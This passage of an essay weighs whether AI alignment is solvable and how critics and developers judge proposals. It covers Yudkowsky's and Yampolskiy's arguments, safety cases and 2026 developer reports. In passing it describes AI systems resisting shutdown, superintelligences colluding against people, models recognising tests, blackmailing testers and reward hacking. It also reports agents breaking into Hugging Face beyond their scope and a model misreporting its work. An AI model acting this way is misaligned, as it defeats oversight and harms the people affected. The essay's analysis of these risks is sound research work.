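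A pivotal task is needed because developers are racing each other. If governments could stop every developer, an AI wouldn't have to stop them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if powerful actors held back, this would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. Under a ban that strict, people could spend decades looking for the ideas in the textbook.

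### The 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* qualifies the claim in its title. Its central claim, quoted in Kraus's (2025) Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the challenge is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". Like *AGI Ruin*, both statements leave open the possibility that people with better techniques and more knowledge could succeed.

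*A Cursed Problem*, the online supplement to the book's chapter 10, takes the same position. It defines the alignment of superintelligence as getting useful work from it "reliably and without causing a catastrophe", and calls this "a very difficult challenge". This goal is stricter than the standard Yudkowsky set in 2022, because an AI with a 49% chance of killing everyone isn't reliable. But a person can aim for reliability and still accept much less in an emergency.

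*An Alchemy, Not a Science* accompanies the next chapter, on how AI companies now approach the problem. The comparison with alchemy suits an inadequacy critic because the alchemists' goal was possible, but not with their methods. Heating and mixing chemicals could never have turned lead into gold, but in 1980 physicists used a particle accelerator to make small amounts of gold from bismuth. Another essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, makes the condition explicit by calling humanity's prospects "quite dim" without some "science of artificial minds".

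Kraus reports three comparisons that Yudkowsky and Soares use to show why alignment is hard. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can accelerate faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker who looks for the one case its designers forgot. Engineers have sometimes overcome each of these difficulties, for example by landing probes on Mars that they had tested only on Earth.

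Yudkowsky and Soares also use the Mars comparison to challenge the idea of aligning each generation of AI with help from the one before. They argue that developers will eventually move from AIs too weak to kill everyone to one that is strong enough, and that earlier tests may not apply to it. Kraus replies that they don't explain why there should be such a clean break. If AI improves in small steps, the first dangerous system may closely resemble the last safe one, and methods that worked on the old system may work on the new one. This is a good objection to their confidence, but even with small steps there will still be a first critical try, when developers run an AI that could kill everyone. If it does, they can't learn from the attempt.

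Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it could help researchers see what happens inside a neural network. But they argue that an AI able to discover an alignment method by itself would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. The imaginary textbook avoids this problem because its methods are guaranteed to have worked, whereas an AI could write a book that looked just as good without that guarantee. Kraus still finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone, and nothing in Yudkowsky and Soares's book proves that an AI can't be both.

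### Reasons to believe that a solution exists

A textbook from the future could contain a solution to alignment only if a solution exists. According to *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, researchers typically use one confident sentence to assert that it does, sometimes with a loose analogy.

Yudkowsky's textbook contains methods that have worked. A person can know that they work without proving that they will never fail, just as a person can know that aeroplanes fly without proving that the next one won't crash. One critic, relying on Arvan's argument that no test can rule out later misbehaviour, objects that nobody could ever write the textbook, because at any date an AI might still turn against people the next day. That objection applies to a textbook that proves its methods will never fail, which Yudkowsky's does not have to do.

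A better argument that a solution is possible starts from the range of possible programs. Yudkowsky holds that intelligence can in principle serve any "compact" goal (roughly, one with a short description). Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis, and he uses it to argue that a superintelligence won't automatically be nice and might care only about making paperclips. But if one could care only about paperclips, we need a reason to think none could care about keeping people alive and free.

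Alignment proposals may have fallen short so far because human welfare has no short description. Yudkowsky thinks the full range of human values is too complicated to teach an AI on the first try. This is a serious obstacle to building an AI with exactly our values, but an AI doesn't have to know everything people value to leave them alive.

Suppose a machine answers questions of exactly 1,000 characters, each chosen from a set of 100. There are 100^1,000, or 10^2,000, possible questions. Suppose also that the machine contains a table that gives, for each question, the most useful answer that does no catastrophic harm, even if that answer is sometimes "no". The machine would be safe, and it would answer questions better than any expert. This description contains no contradiction, so the machine is logically possible.

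But the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, too few to store the table. A physically possible version would have to be a far shorter program that gave similar answers. Human brains show that a compact system can deal sensibly with a huge range of questions, but they don't show that such a system can be both superintelligent and safe.

*alignment is infinite* argues that some systems smarter than humanity are fine to create. One example is humanity next year, which will be smarter than humanity is now. The essay adds that people genetically modified to be somewhat smarter than anyone alive would probably be fine too, as would some kind of mind upload, a copy of a person's mind that runs on a computer. It calls the problem of creating some such system "quite solvable", but treats alignment as a whole as an endless undertaking. These examples refute the idea that anything smarter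 than us must be dangerous, but they are weak evidence about a machine that is far smarter, because next year's humanity will be only slightly ahead of this year's and will consist mostly of the same people.

Other arguments for a solution appeal to past feats of engineering. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes an early essay in which Yudkowsky compares declaring friendly AI impossible to declaring the same of heavier-than-air flight, useful nuclear energy or travel to the Moon. A commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?* argues that a problem always looks impossible to people who don't know how to solve it, and cites the physicist Lord Kelvin, who declared that the influence of living things on matter was "infinitely beyond" the reach of science.

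Remmelt Ellen replies that some problems looked impossible because they were impossible. People spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines, and Leonardo da Vinci told them in 1494 to take their place with the alchemists. The mathematician David Hilbert tried for decades to give mathematics secure foundations, and was still promising "We will know!" after Gödel had found his first incompleteness theorem. Ellen accepts that alignment may prove very hard but solvable, as flight did, but he thinks it could equally be "the perpetual motion machine of our time".

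Ellen is right that a list of successes can't settle the question, because it leaves out the failures. But flight and perpetual motion already looked different before either was settled. The inventors of the aeroplane knew that heavier-than-air flight was possible because birds do it, whereas nobody had ever seen a wheel turn forever without a source of energy. For alignment, the closest existing example is a person who looks after someone much weaker, such as a parent with a baby. That is some evidence that a solution is possible, but parents have the advantages of having been babies themselves and of sharing most of their biology with their children, and an AI would have neither.

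### Leaving the question open

A critic can reject every existing proposal without deciding whether a solution exists. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, suggested dividing one's confidence between several levels of difficulty. His scale runs from trivial to impossible, and the levels in between are inventing the steam engine, running the Apollo programme and solving the P versus NP problem. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, and it has been open since 1971.

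*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses this scale. Its author thinks alignment may well be as hard as the Apollo programme and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, "though I think it could be close to that". In a comment on *IABIED book review*, the reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also favours Olah's approach, because experts disagree so much.

Someone who reasons this way can also work out how much the failures so far should count. Suppose that a critic starts out 80% confident that a workable method exists. She also thinks that if one does exist, researchers had a 30% chance of finding it by now. They haven't found it, so by Bayes' theorem her new confidence should be:

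(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 0.74

Someone who was 80% confident that an alignment method exists might still be 74% confident after years of failed attempts. If the search had been thorough enough to have a 90% chance of finding a method that exists, that confidence would fall to about 29%. How strongly the failure to find a method suggests that none exists therefore depends on how hard people have looked.

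*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that people have hardly looked for a solution. When it appeared, it estimated that about 300 researchers were working on alignment and perhaps 100,000 people were making AI more capable. OpenAI's team for aligning more powerful systems had about seven members. The essay harshly criticizes existing work but treats the problem as solvable. If few people were trying, their failure was a reason to reject their methods, but only weak evidence that nobody could do better.

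### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy criticizes alignment researchers for assuming that the control problem is solvable. He argues that nobody has published a proof, "or even rigorous argumentation", that it can be solved even in principle. He says standard practice in computer science is to show that a problem doesn't belong to a class of unsolvable problems before investing in solving it.

Researchers often look for a solution before they know whether one exists. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a procedure to tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians worked on the problem for seventy years without knowing whether such a procedure was possible. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that it isn't, but by then people had found procedures for several useful types of equation. For many problems, the only known way to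 show that a solution exists is to find it, so researchers could never start if they had to show that first.

Yampolskiy's opponents can also reply that nobody has shown the problem to be unsolvable for the systems people choose to build. Undecidability theorems apply to programs in general, but a developer has to control only the one they build. Yampolskiy concedes part of this when he calls control of deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way, "a much easier and theoretically solvable problem".

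His paper is inconsistent about how much is known. He writes in the introduction that "the AI Control Problem is not solvable", but in the next section he writes that nobody can yet say with confidence whether it is solvable. He may mean that nobody knew before he made his arguments. If so, his conclusion depends on those arguments, and his opponents' failure to prove the opposite does not support it.

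Ellen had a point when he told a reader who believed in aligned superintelligence that "the burden of proof is on you". The reader had claimed, with little justification, that an aligned AI could design a successor so robust that it would suffer practically no errors until the end of the universe. But Ellen's own claim that no such AI is possible needs proof just as much. An agnostic critic makes neither claim, and so only has to explain what is wrong with the proposals.

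The burden of proof also depends on what someone wants to do. A company that wants to run a superintelligence should have to show that it is safe, just as a surgeon can't justify a new operation by saying that nobody has proved it fatal. But a scientist shouldn't have to prove that alignment is possible before studying it. A reasonable hope is enough, as it is for a researcher looking for a safer operation.

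### Yudkowsky's remarks about impossibility

Several of Yudkowsky's remarks sound like those of someone who thinks alignment is impossible. Yampolskiy opens his paper with a page of quotations, including one he attributes to "young Eliezer Yudkowsky": "You can't prove an AI correct. It's impossible!"

Yudkowsky later changed his mind. In an essay from around 2006, he wrote that engineers proved computer chips correct by combining human intelligence with algorithms, because neither was enough alone. He suggested that an AI with both abilities might verify changes to its own code and keep its goals stable through many of them. The early remark fits his later admission that he had used "impossible" loosely. In *AGI Ruin* he says that he isn't even talking about "provable" alignment, so he can reject current proposals and no longer needs a view on whether provable alignment is possible.

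One passage in *AGI Ruin* is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's disclaimer. He writes that two fundamentally different approaches to alignment are "unsolvable for two different sets of reasons". One is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so that nobody needs to stop it. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which has different goals but lets people correct it or switch it off. He argues that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow shutdown without seeking it.

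Alignment is impossible if these are the only two approaches and neither can ever work. But Yudkowsky's explanation supports a weaker claim than "unsolvable" suggests. He says the first approach is out of reach "for our first try" and the second "looks unworkable". MIRI's failure to find a formula is evidence that the problem is hard, but doesn't prove that no formula exists.

Yudkowsky's most quoted remark of this kind comes from a 2023 debate with George Hotz, a programmer who founded a self-driving car company. Yudkowsky compared people who hope to play superintelligences off against each other to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who add gears until they can no longer see the flaw. The reason the machine can't work is simpler than the machine. Likewise, he said, if none of the superintelligences wants people to live happily ever after, no clever arrangement of them will produce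 that result.

Listeners disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant. One transcribed the passage and thought he seemed to be calling alignment impossible. Another took him to mean that an aligned superintelligence is possible but extremely difficult, and that getting one from current machine learning is nearly impossible. A third found the question confusing because Yudkowsky had said many times that alignment was merely hard.

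The comparison with energy isn't exact. Energy is conserved, so a machine can't create it if none of its parts do, but no similar law applies to good outcomes. A baker may not care whether his customers live or die, but he still sells them bread because he wants their money. To rule out a similar arrangement between people and superintelligences, Yudkowsky needs to explain why the superintelligences would gain nothing by keeping a bargain with us.

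*AGI Ruin* explains why using one AI to check another's work might fail. Suppose an AI with the secret goal of making staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI with the secret goal of making paperclips checks the design for danger. The first AI could commit itself to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the second can verify this commitment by reasoning about the first one's code, it has a good reason to approve a design that would kill everyone. People can't take part in such deals because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Yudkowsky therefore expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

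This argument depends on how well AIs can read and trust each other's commitments, which nobody has been able to observe in superintelligences. Kraus adds that alignment might not need to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Even partly aligned AIs might refuse such a deal or report it.

But if Yudkowsky is right about these deals, he has ruled out every scheme in which all the superintelligences are unaligned and people rely on rivalry between them for protection. That class of methods would be impossible, and critics wouldn't have to examine each new version. The result wouldn't apply to AIs too weak to make such commitments, to methods of aligning a single AI, or to groups that include an aligned superintelligence. Somebody would still have to build the aligned one, which Yudkowsky thinks people could probably do in six months if they had the textbook.

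## When a critic can call a proposal adequate

If Yudkowsky is right about deals between superintelligences, critics can dismiss a whole class of proposals without reading them. Usually a critic has to read the design first, and there is little point in reading it unless it could pass. A critic can make an adequacy judgment only under these conditions:

1. The critic fixes the standard before examining the proposal.
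2. Some possible proposal would meet the standard.
3. People could get evidence that a proposal meets the standard before they use the AI.

Anna's work as the engineer who inspects a town's bridge designs shows why each condition matters. If she chose the required load after seeing the drawings, she could fail any bridge by requiring slightly more than it could carry. If the building code required a bridge to carry any load, however heavy, she would know before seeing a design that she had to fail it. And if the only way to test a bridge were to send the whole town across it at once, she couldn't responsibly pass any design, even if some were strong enough.

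Even if one of these conditions isn't met, a critic can be right to reject a proposal because relying on it untested would put many people at risk, but that rejection isn't a judgment about whether the proposal is adequate.

### Total safety and the first critical try

Yampolskiy states his standard in advance: a superintelligence must never make a single mistake, however capable it becomes. He also argues that no possible proposal could meet this standard, so he can never call a proposal for total safety adequate. He would have to reject both a design with a 40% chance of ever causing a catastrophe and one with a one-in-a-million chance, although the first is 400,000 times as likely to cause one.

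He could still judge both designs against a lower standard, such as at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe per century. He would then have to argue that a particular design was riskier than that. The paradoxical order "Disobey!" wouldn't help him, because it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

Yudkowsky's standard is a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks some possible proposal would meet it. He also wants good reason to believe that the AI is safe, but he doubts that good behaviour in weaker AIs will carry over to the first critical try. If developers can test only weaker AIs, and those tests give no evidence about the stronger one, he can't tell a design that meets his standard from one that would kill everyone.

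Tests have already missed failures on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about testing. It also supports people who expect developers to learn from their mistakes, though developers can do this only if they survive the mistakes.

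Theory can be evidence as well as tests. Engineers who had tested a Mars probe only on Earth could still expect it to land, because they understood gravity and the Martian atmosphere well enough to calculate what would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares want a comparable science of artificial minds, which would let Yudkowsky call a design adequate before anyone ran it. Until people develop that science, he is in the same position as Anna with the untestable bridge.

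### Rejecting a design unread

Patent examiners can reject a perpetual motion machine without working out what each part does. The British patent office treats a machine that contradicts well-established physical laws as having no industrial use. The American patent office seldom asks for a working model, but it makes an exception for perpetual motion. In the 1980s it refused a patent to Joseph Newman, who claimed that his machine produced more energy than it consumed. He sued, and when the National Bureau of Standards tested the machine, it produced less energy than it consumed in every test.

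The examiners could have predicted this result because the conservation of energy applies to every machine. But they also had to check that Newman's claim contradicted that law. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox built a clock that he advertised as a perpetual motion machine. Changes in air pressure wound it, so it worked without breaking any law of physics. An examiner who rejected it because of the word "perpetual" would have been wrong.

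Computer scientists responded differently to an impossibility proof from 1985. Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank account and must agree on whether a payment has gone through. Messages can take any length of time, and one computer may crash. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure, meaning one that makes no random choices, can guarantee that the working computers will agree.

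The other computers can't tell whether a computer has crashed or is just slow. If they wait for its message, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead, it may still be running and reach a different decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that the computers can start in a state where either decision is still possible. From any such state, an unlucky order of messages can lead to another, so the computers may never decide.

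Engineers got around the proof by relaxing one of its assumptions. One method lets the computers toss coins, which makes it vanishingly unlikely that they will never agree. If each round had an even chance of producing agreement, the chance of having none after 20 rounds would be about one in a million. Another method assumes that messages will eventually start arriving within some time limit. Paxos, a procedure invented by Leslie Lamport, never lets two computers settle on different answers, but it can stall while the network is unreliable. Many large databases now rely on Paxos or something similar.

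Most of the alignment theorems are more like the 1985 proof than like the conservation of energy. The cautious checker gets around the harm theorem by refusing some harmless programs, much as Paxos gets around the 1985 proof by sometimes stalling. Similarly, an AI that makes only changes it can prove safe gets around Gumbau Mezquita's theorem by giving up some improvements.

No known law rules out every design for a superintelligence that is merely very unlikely to kill everyone. Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion therefore justifies rejecting a proposal unread only if the proposal promises perfect safety for all time.

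The 1985 case is more encouraging than alignment in one respect. Lamport could prove what Paxos would still guarantee, and the drawback was an occasional delay. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence restricted enough to be safe would still be useful, or stated precisely which property the restrictions should preserve. The theorems don't settle whether a working design exists.

One way to test an argument that claims to cover every design is to apply it to something that already works. The blogger segyges applies this test to an argument about AI and finds that the argument would also seem to rule out the autocorrect on a phone. Checking all of autocorrect's possible outputs at every keystroke would take far too long, but autocorrect doesn't check them all. The conservation of energy passes the same test, because no machine has ever violated it.

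### One proposal under several standards

Suppose a laboratory proposes an AI called Lighthouse, which would outperform the best humans in practically every field. It would run on an isolated computer and could act on the world only by answering written questions from a panel of experts. Its makers argue that it has a 3% chance of killing everyone on first use. They offer no guarantee about later versions if it rewrites itself.

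| Standard | Verdict on Lighthouse | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never a mistake, at any level of capability (Yampolskiy) | Must reject | Nothing |
| About one failure in a billion (the rate Yao expects society to demand) | Must reject | A risk 30 million times lower |
| Safety, with or without all the main benefits (Carlsmith) | May accept as a way of handling the problem | Evidence that its restrictions won't hold |
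| Less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people, and able to do a pivotal task (Yudkowsky) | May accept if it can do the task and there is good reason to believe the 3% | A task too modest to stop rivals, or a weak argument for the 3% |

Carlsmith's definition describes an outcome. If Lighthouse worked as planned, its makers would have a superintelligence they could use safely, at least for limited tasks. The definition sets no maximum risk, so it doesn't settle whether this outcome justifies a 3% chance of failure.

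Under Yudkowsky's standard, the restrictions cause a different problem. If the panel asks only about medicine, Lighthouse won't stop a rival from building something worse, so it fails for the same reason as the sponge. If the panel asks for a plan to stop every rival, people will have to carry out a plan they can't fully check. The 3% then becomes harder to believe, because isolating the computer doesn't protect against a harmful plan that people carry out themselves.

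A 3% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths. A government that could prevent anyone from building such an AI would have good reason to reject Lighthouse, even if it passed Yudkowsky's test. He chose his threshold for a world where he thinks the alternative is almost certain extinction. Someone who expected a rival to switch on an AI next month that had a 40% chance of killing everyone might accept Lighthouse if it could prevent that.

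Anyone who accepts the first use must also decide how to handle self-modification. If every new version carried its own 3% risk, the total risk would pass 50% with the 23rd version. A sensible judge would therefore require either that Lighthouse be unable to rewrite itself or that every new version go through the same review.

Critics who might accept a 3% risk will still argue about whether the figure is right. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt used parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his sums. No such records exist for superintelligences, so the 3% has to come from an argument.

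Suppose the laboratory bases its figure on tests of weaker versions. Let c be the probability that these results carry over to Lighthouse, and let r be the probability of catastrophe if they don't. Then

risk = c × 3% + (1 − c) × r

An optimist who sets c at 95% and r at 20% gets a total risk of about 4%. A pessimist who sets c at 50% and r at 90% gets 46.5%, so even she could accept Lighthouse under Yudkowsky's threshold. If she lowers c to 40%, the risk rises to about 55% and Lighthouse no longer meets the threshold.

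More tests of the same kind would do little to persuade her. Even if perfect results on the weaker versions reduced the 3% to zero, her original estimate would fall only from 46.5% to 45%. The laboratory would have to give her a reason to raise c, for example by predicting in writing how each stronger version would behave and being right several times in a row. That would still be weaker evidence about the first critical try.

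### Limited claims that an impossibility critic can judge

Someone who believes general alignment is impossible can still judge a proposal with a narrower aim without contradiction. Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, takes this position in the November 2026 paper that calls alignment unsolvable. Großmann denies that anyone can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, but accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, for example by limiting an agent to approved actions.

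Suppose a travel agency's AI may only search for flights, hold a seat for an hour and message the customer. A critic who agreed with Großmann could inspect the software that enforces these limits and pass or fail it. If the software also let the AI charge the customer's card, it would fail, and the programmers would know what to fix.

Großmann's word "unsolvable" is stronger than the argument for it, which is mostly about guarantees. Surgeons can't guarantee that removing an appendix will go well, but they have a solution to appendicitis. Großmann replies that rare failures accumulate. At one failure per million uses, an AI that people use ten million times a day will fail about ten times a day, and an AI that copies itself could spread a single failure much further. This is a good reason to set a stricter standard for a widely used AI, but some design might still meet it. An airline can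 survive ten wrong bookings a day, so the standard for an AI that books flights can be looser than the standard for one that could cause human extinction by failing once.

Großmann also considers Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues that combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that calculates how likely the AI is to stay within the specification. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model, and that an accurate world model is a demanding assumption in an open and changing environment. Anna would make this kind of criticism, because it identifies the weak part of the proposal. The designers could respond by using the AI in a simpler environment.

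The same paper gives a reason to fix the standard in advance. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, it would probably have counted as aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, people judging only by results could call that AI misaligned. Großmann warns that unless people fix the intention independently of the outcome, they can describe almost any harm as "unintended", which makes claims of misalignment hard to falsify. Courts avoid this in negligence cases by asking what the defendant could have known at the time.

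People's values may change after they set a standard, and Großmann adds that AI systems may help to change them. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* makes a similar point by comparing alignment to marriage or raising children, which people have to keep working at. One commenter replied that a system generally competent at this continuing work would count as a solution. Changes in values matter less for a standard about catastrophe. Opinions about acceptable speech have changed a great deal in fifty years, but hardly anyone has come to want human extinction. A judge can also pass a system and keep checking it, just as aviation regulators approve a type of aircraft and then require regular inspections.

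### The charge that the case for doom is unfalsifiable

Barnett and colleagues, who argue that no evidence could change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, have a commercial interest in the dispute. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work and builds simulated environments for training AI agents. Their essay begins, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." Mechanize would lose its business if AI development were halted, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. This is a reason to check the essay's claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

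Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence, which they agree would be unreasonable. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could use the same argument to explain away anyone's good behaviour. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

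The comparison with the colleague leaves out what Yudkowsky and Soares say about training. We trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people who bake for their colleagues. A closer comparison is a job applicant who has rehearsed every answer with a coach. His politeness in the interview is some evidence of good character, but less than it would be without the coaching.

S.K., who wrote a point-by-point reply to the essay, argues that no current AI could take over the world or survive without people. So an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now. Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, that an aligned AI would never attempt a takeover, and that a misaligned AI this weak would hold back 95% of the time. If she sees no attempt, her probability that the AI is misaligned should fall only from 50% to about 49%.

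S.K. explains in reply why peaceful behaviour is weak evidence of alignment, but this explanation also supports part of the charge. If aligned and misaligned AIs behave almost identically until one of them can win, watching for takeover attempts won't settle the dispute in time.

Other behaviour might help to settle the question, but the two sides interpret it differently. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in cases where AI systems blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is all too human, since Hitler was human. S.K. thinks some AI behaviour is alien, such as several chatbots' fascination with spirals, but adds that human drives wouldn't be reassuring either, because making AIs safe could then be as hard as preventing people from committing genocide.

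Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory gains little support from evidence that its defenders explain only afterwards, but this applies to both sides. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes the reasoning of one agent, which noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Yudkowsky could say that the AI knew what people wanted and did something else. Barnett and colleagues could say that they had named reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by unintended means, as a plausible future risk. Both theories fit the incident, so it doesn't strongly favour either.

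One commenter on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to the insistence on counting only empirical evidence. An engineer can show by calculation that a bridge will fall before anyone builds it. But her calculation relies on measurements of how steel behaves, and Barnett and colleagues ask for similar support when they say that predictions must follow from a theory backed by evidence.

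Like Kraus, Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a clean break between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs that can. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect developers to find and fix problems during this middle stage, as they did when language models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5. That improvement is evidence for their view, but it all comes from systems too weak to kill everyone. Before the first critical try, the prediction that there will be no disaster is as hard to test as Yudkowsky's prediction of disaster.

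The charge is most damaging if Yudkowsky rejects every proposal because evidence from weaker AIs is insufficient, without saying what other evidence would satisfy him. The textbook shows that he thinks a safe design is possible. To show that he could recognise one in time, he would need to describe what people could predict if they had a sufficient science of artificial minds.

### Developers' verdicts in 2026

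AI companies have begun to judge whether their own systems are adequate, and some use safety cases, a method from older safety-critical industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Neither definition requires total safety, so some possible system could pass.

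Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model released in July, reports the company's pre-release tests. Anthropic had assessed Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, as posing "very low alignment risk". It found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. The assessment of Opus 5 therefore relies partly on the assessment of Fable 5, which is reasonable for two similar models from the same company, provided that the earlier assessment was right.

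Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how the company argues that a model is unlikely to sabotage people's work. One claim, about what to expect before testing, draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard researchers find it to produce models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. Another claim draws on tests of the model itself. A critic can dispute each claim separately, for example by arguing that experience with earlier models is a poor guide to a much more capable one.

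These ratings cover particular models under particular conditions. In May, Anthropic (2026) judged that catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 were low "given our current mitigations". That judgment doesn't cover a stolen copy running without those mitigations. "Low" and "very low" also have no numerical definitions, so two readers could agree with a rating while one takes it to mean a 1% risk and the other a one-in-a-million risk.

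Anthropic also rated the alignment risk of Opus 4.8 "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He thinks that the risk will keep rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this. If he is right, a "very low" rating for one model gives little assurance about a model released two years later.

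A developer can judge its own model inadequate, as OpenAI did in September when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base, so it was rejecting this version rather than the whole approach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users, a standard that a model can fail without posing any risk of catastrophe.

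The same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

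The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports some specific requirements in the guidelines. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, set thresholds at which training stops, keep records that the AI can't alter, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use by the company's own staff or release to the public, so a model could meet all of them and still be unsafe to release.

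OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. During research, the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". A pass at that stage is therefore mostly a judgment about control, and it assumes that the restrictions will hold against the model being trained. OpenAI tests that assumption by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. These tests can reveal weaknesses that today's models can find, but perhaps not those that a superintelligence would find.

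A verdict on one model may not apply to a group of models. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues on models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. Organisations of several such models achieved business goals more effectively than single models did but followed the ethical principles less well. Großmann also cites Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. These models then refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, which suggests that a model may score well partly because it recognises the test.

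None of these companies claims to have shown that a superintelligence would be safe. Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky could accept that Claude Opus 5 poses very little risk and still reject every existing proposal for aligning a superintelligence.

OpenAI has begun to discuss standards for more powerful systems. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He didn't say what the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably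 monitor a model's behaviour. They also warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

The plan would set a standard before anyone builds the system, but only once developers agree on how capable a model may be and how reliable the monitoring must be. Perplexity could help them set the capability limit, since it tracks capability. It can't show whether a model is safe, because an AI with harmful goals could predict text just as well as one without them.

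## What each position commits its holders to

Under OpenAI's plan, developers would stop at an agreed limit until they could monitor their models reliably, and then continue. Other people want to ban superintelligence, but they disagree about whether anything should ever end the ban. An impossibility critic who accepts no risk has to oppose ever building superintelligence. An inadequacy critic thinks a good enough method may exist, and so has to say what would justify lifting a ban.

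### Permanent and conditional bans

In 2024 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research, aiming to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In a 2026 statement quoted by Großmann, the institute said that AI development should stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". This is an inadequacy critic's demand, because it sets a condition for ending the ban. Yudkowsky argued similarly in TIME in 2023 that governments would close the whole field tomorrow if they held it even to the lesser engineering standards for a bridge meant to carry a couple of thousand cars.

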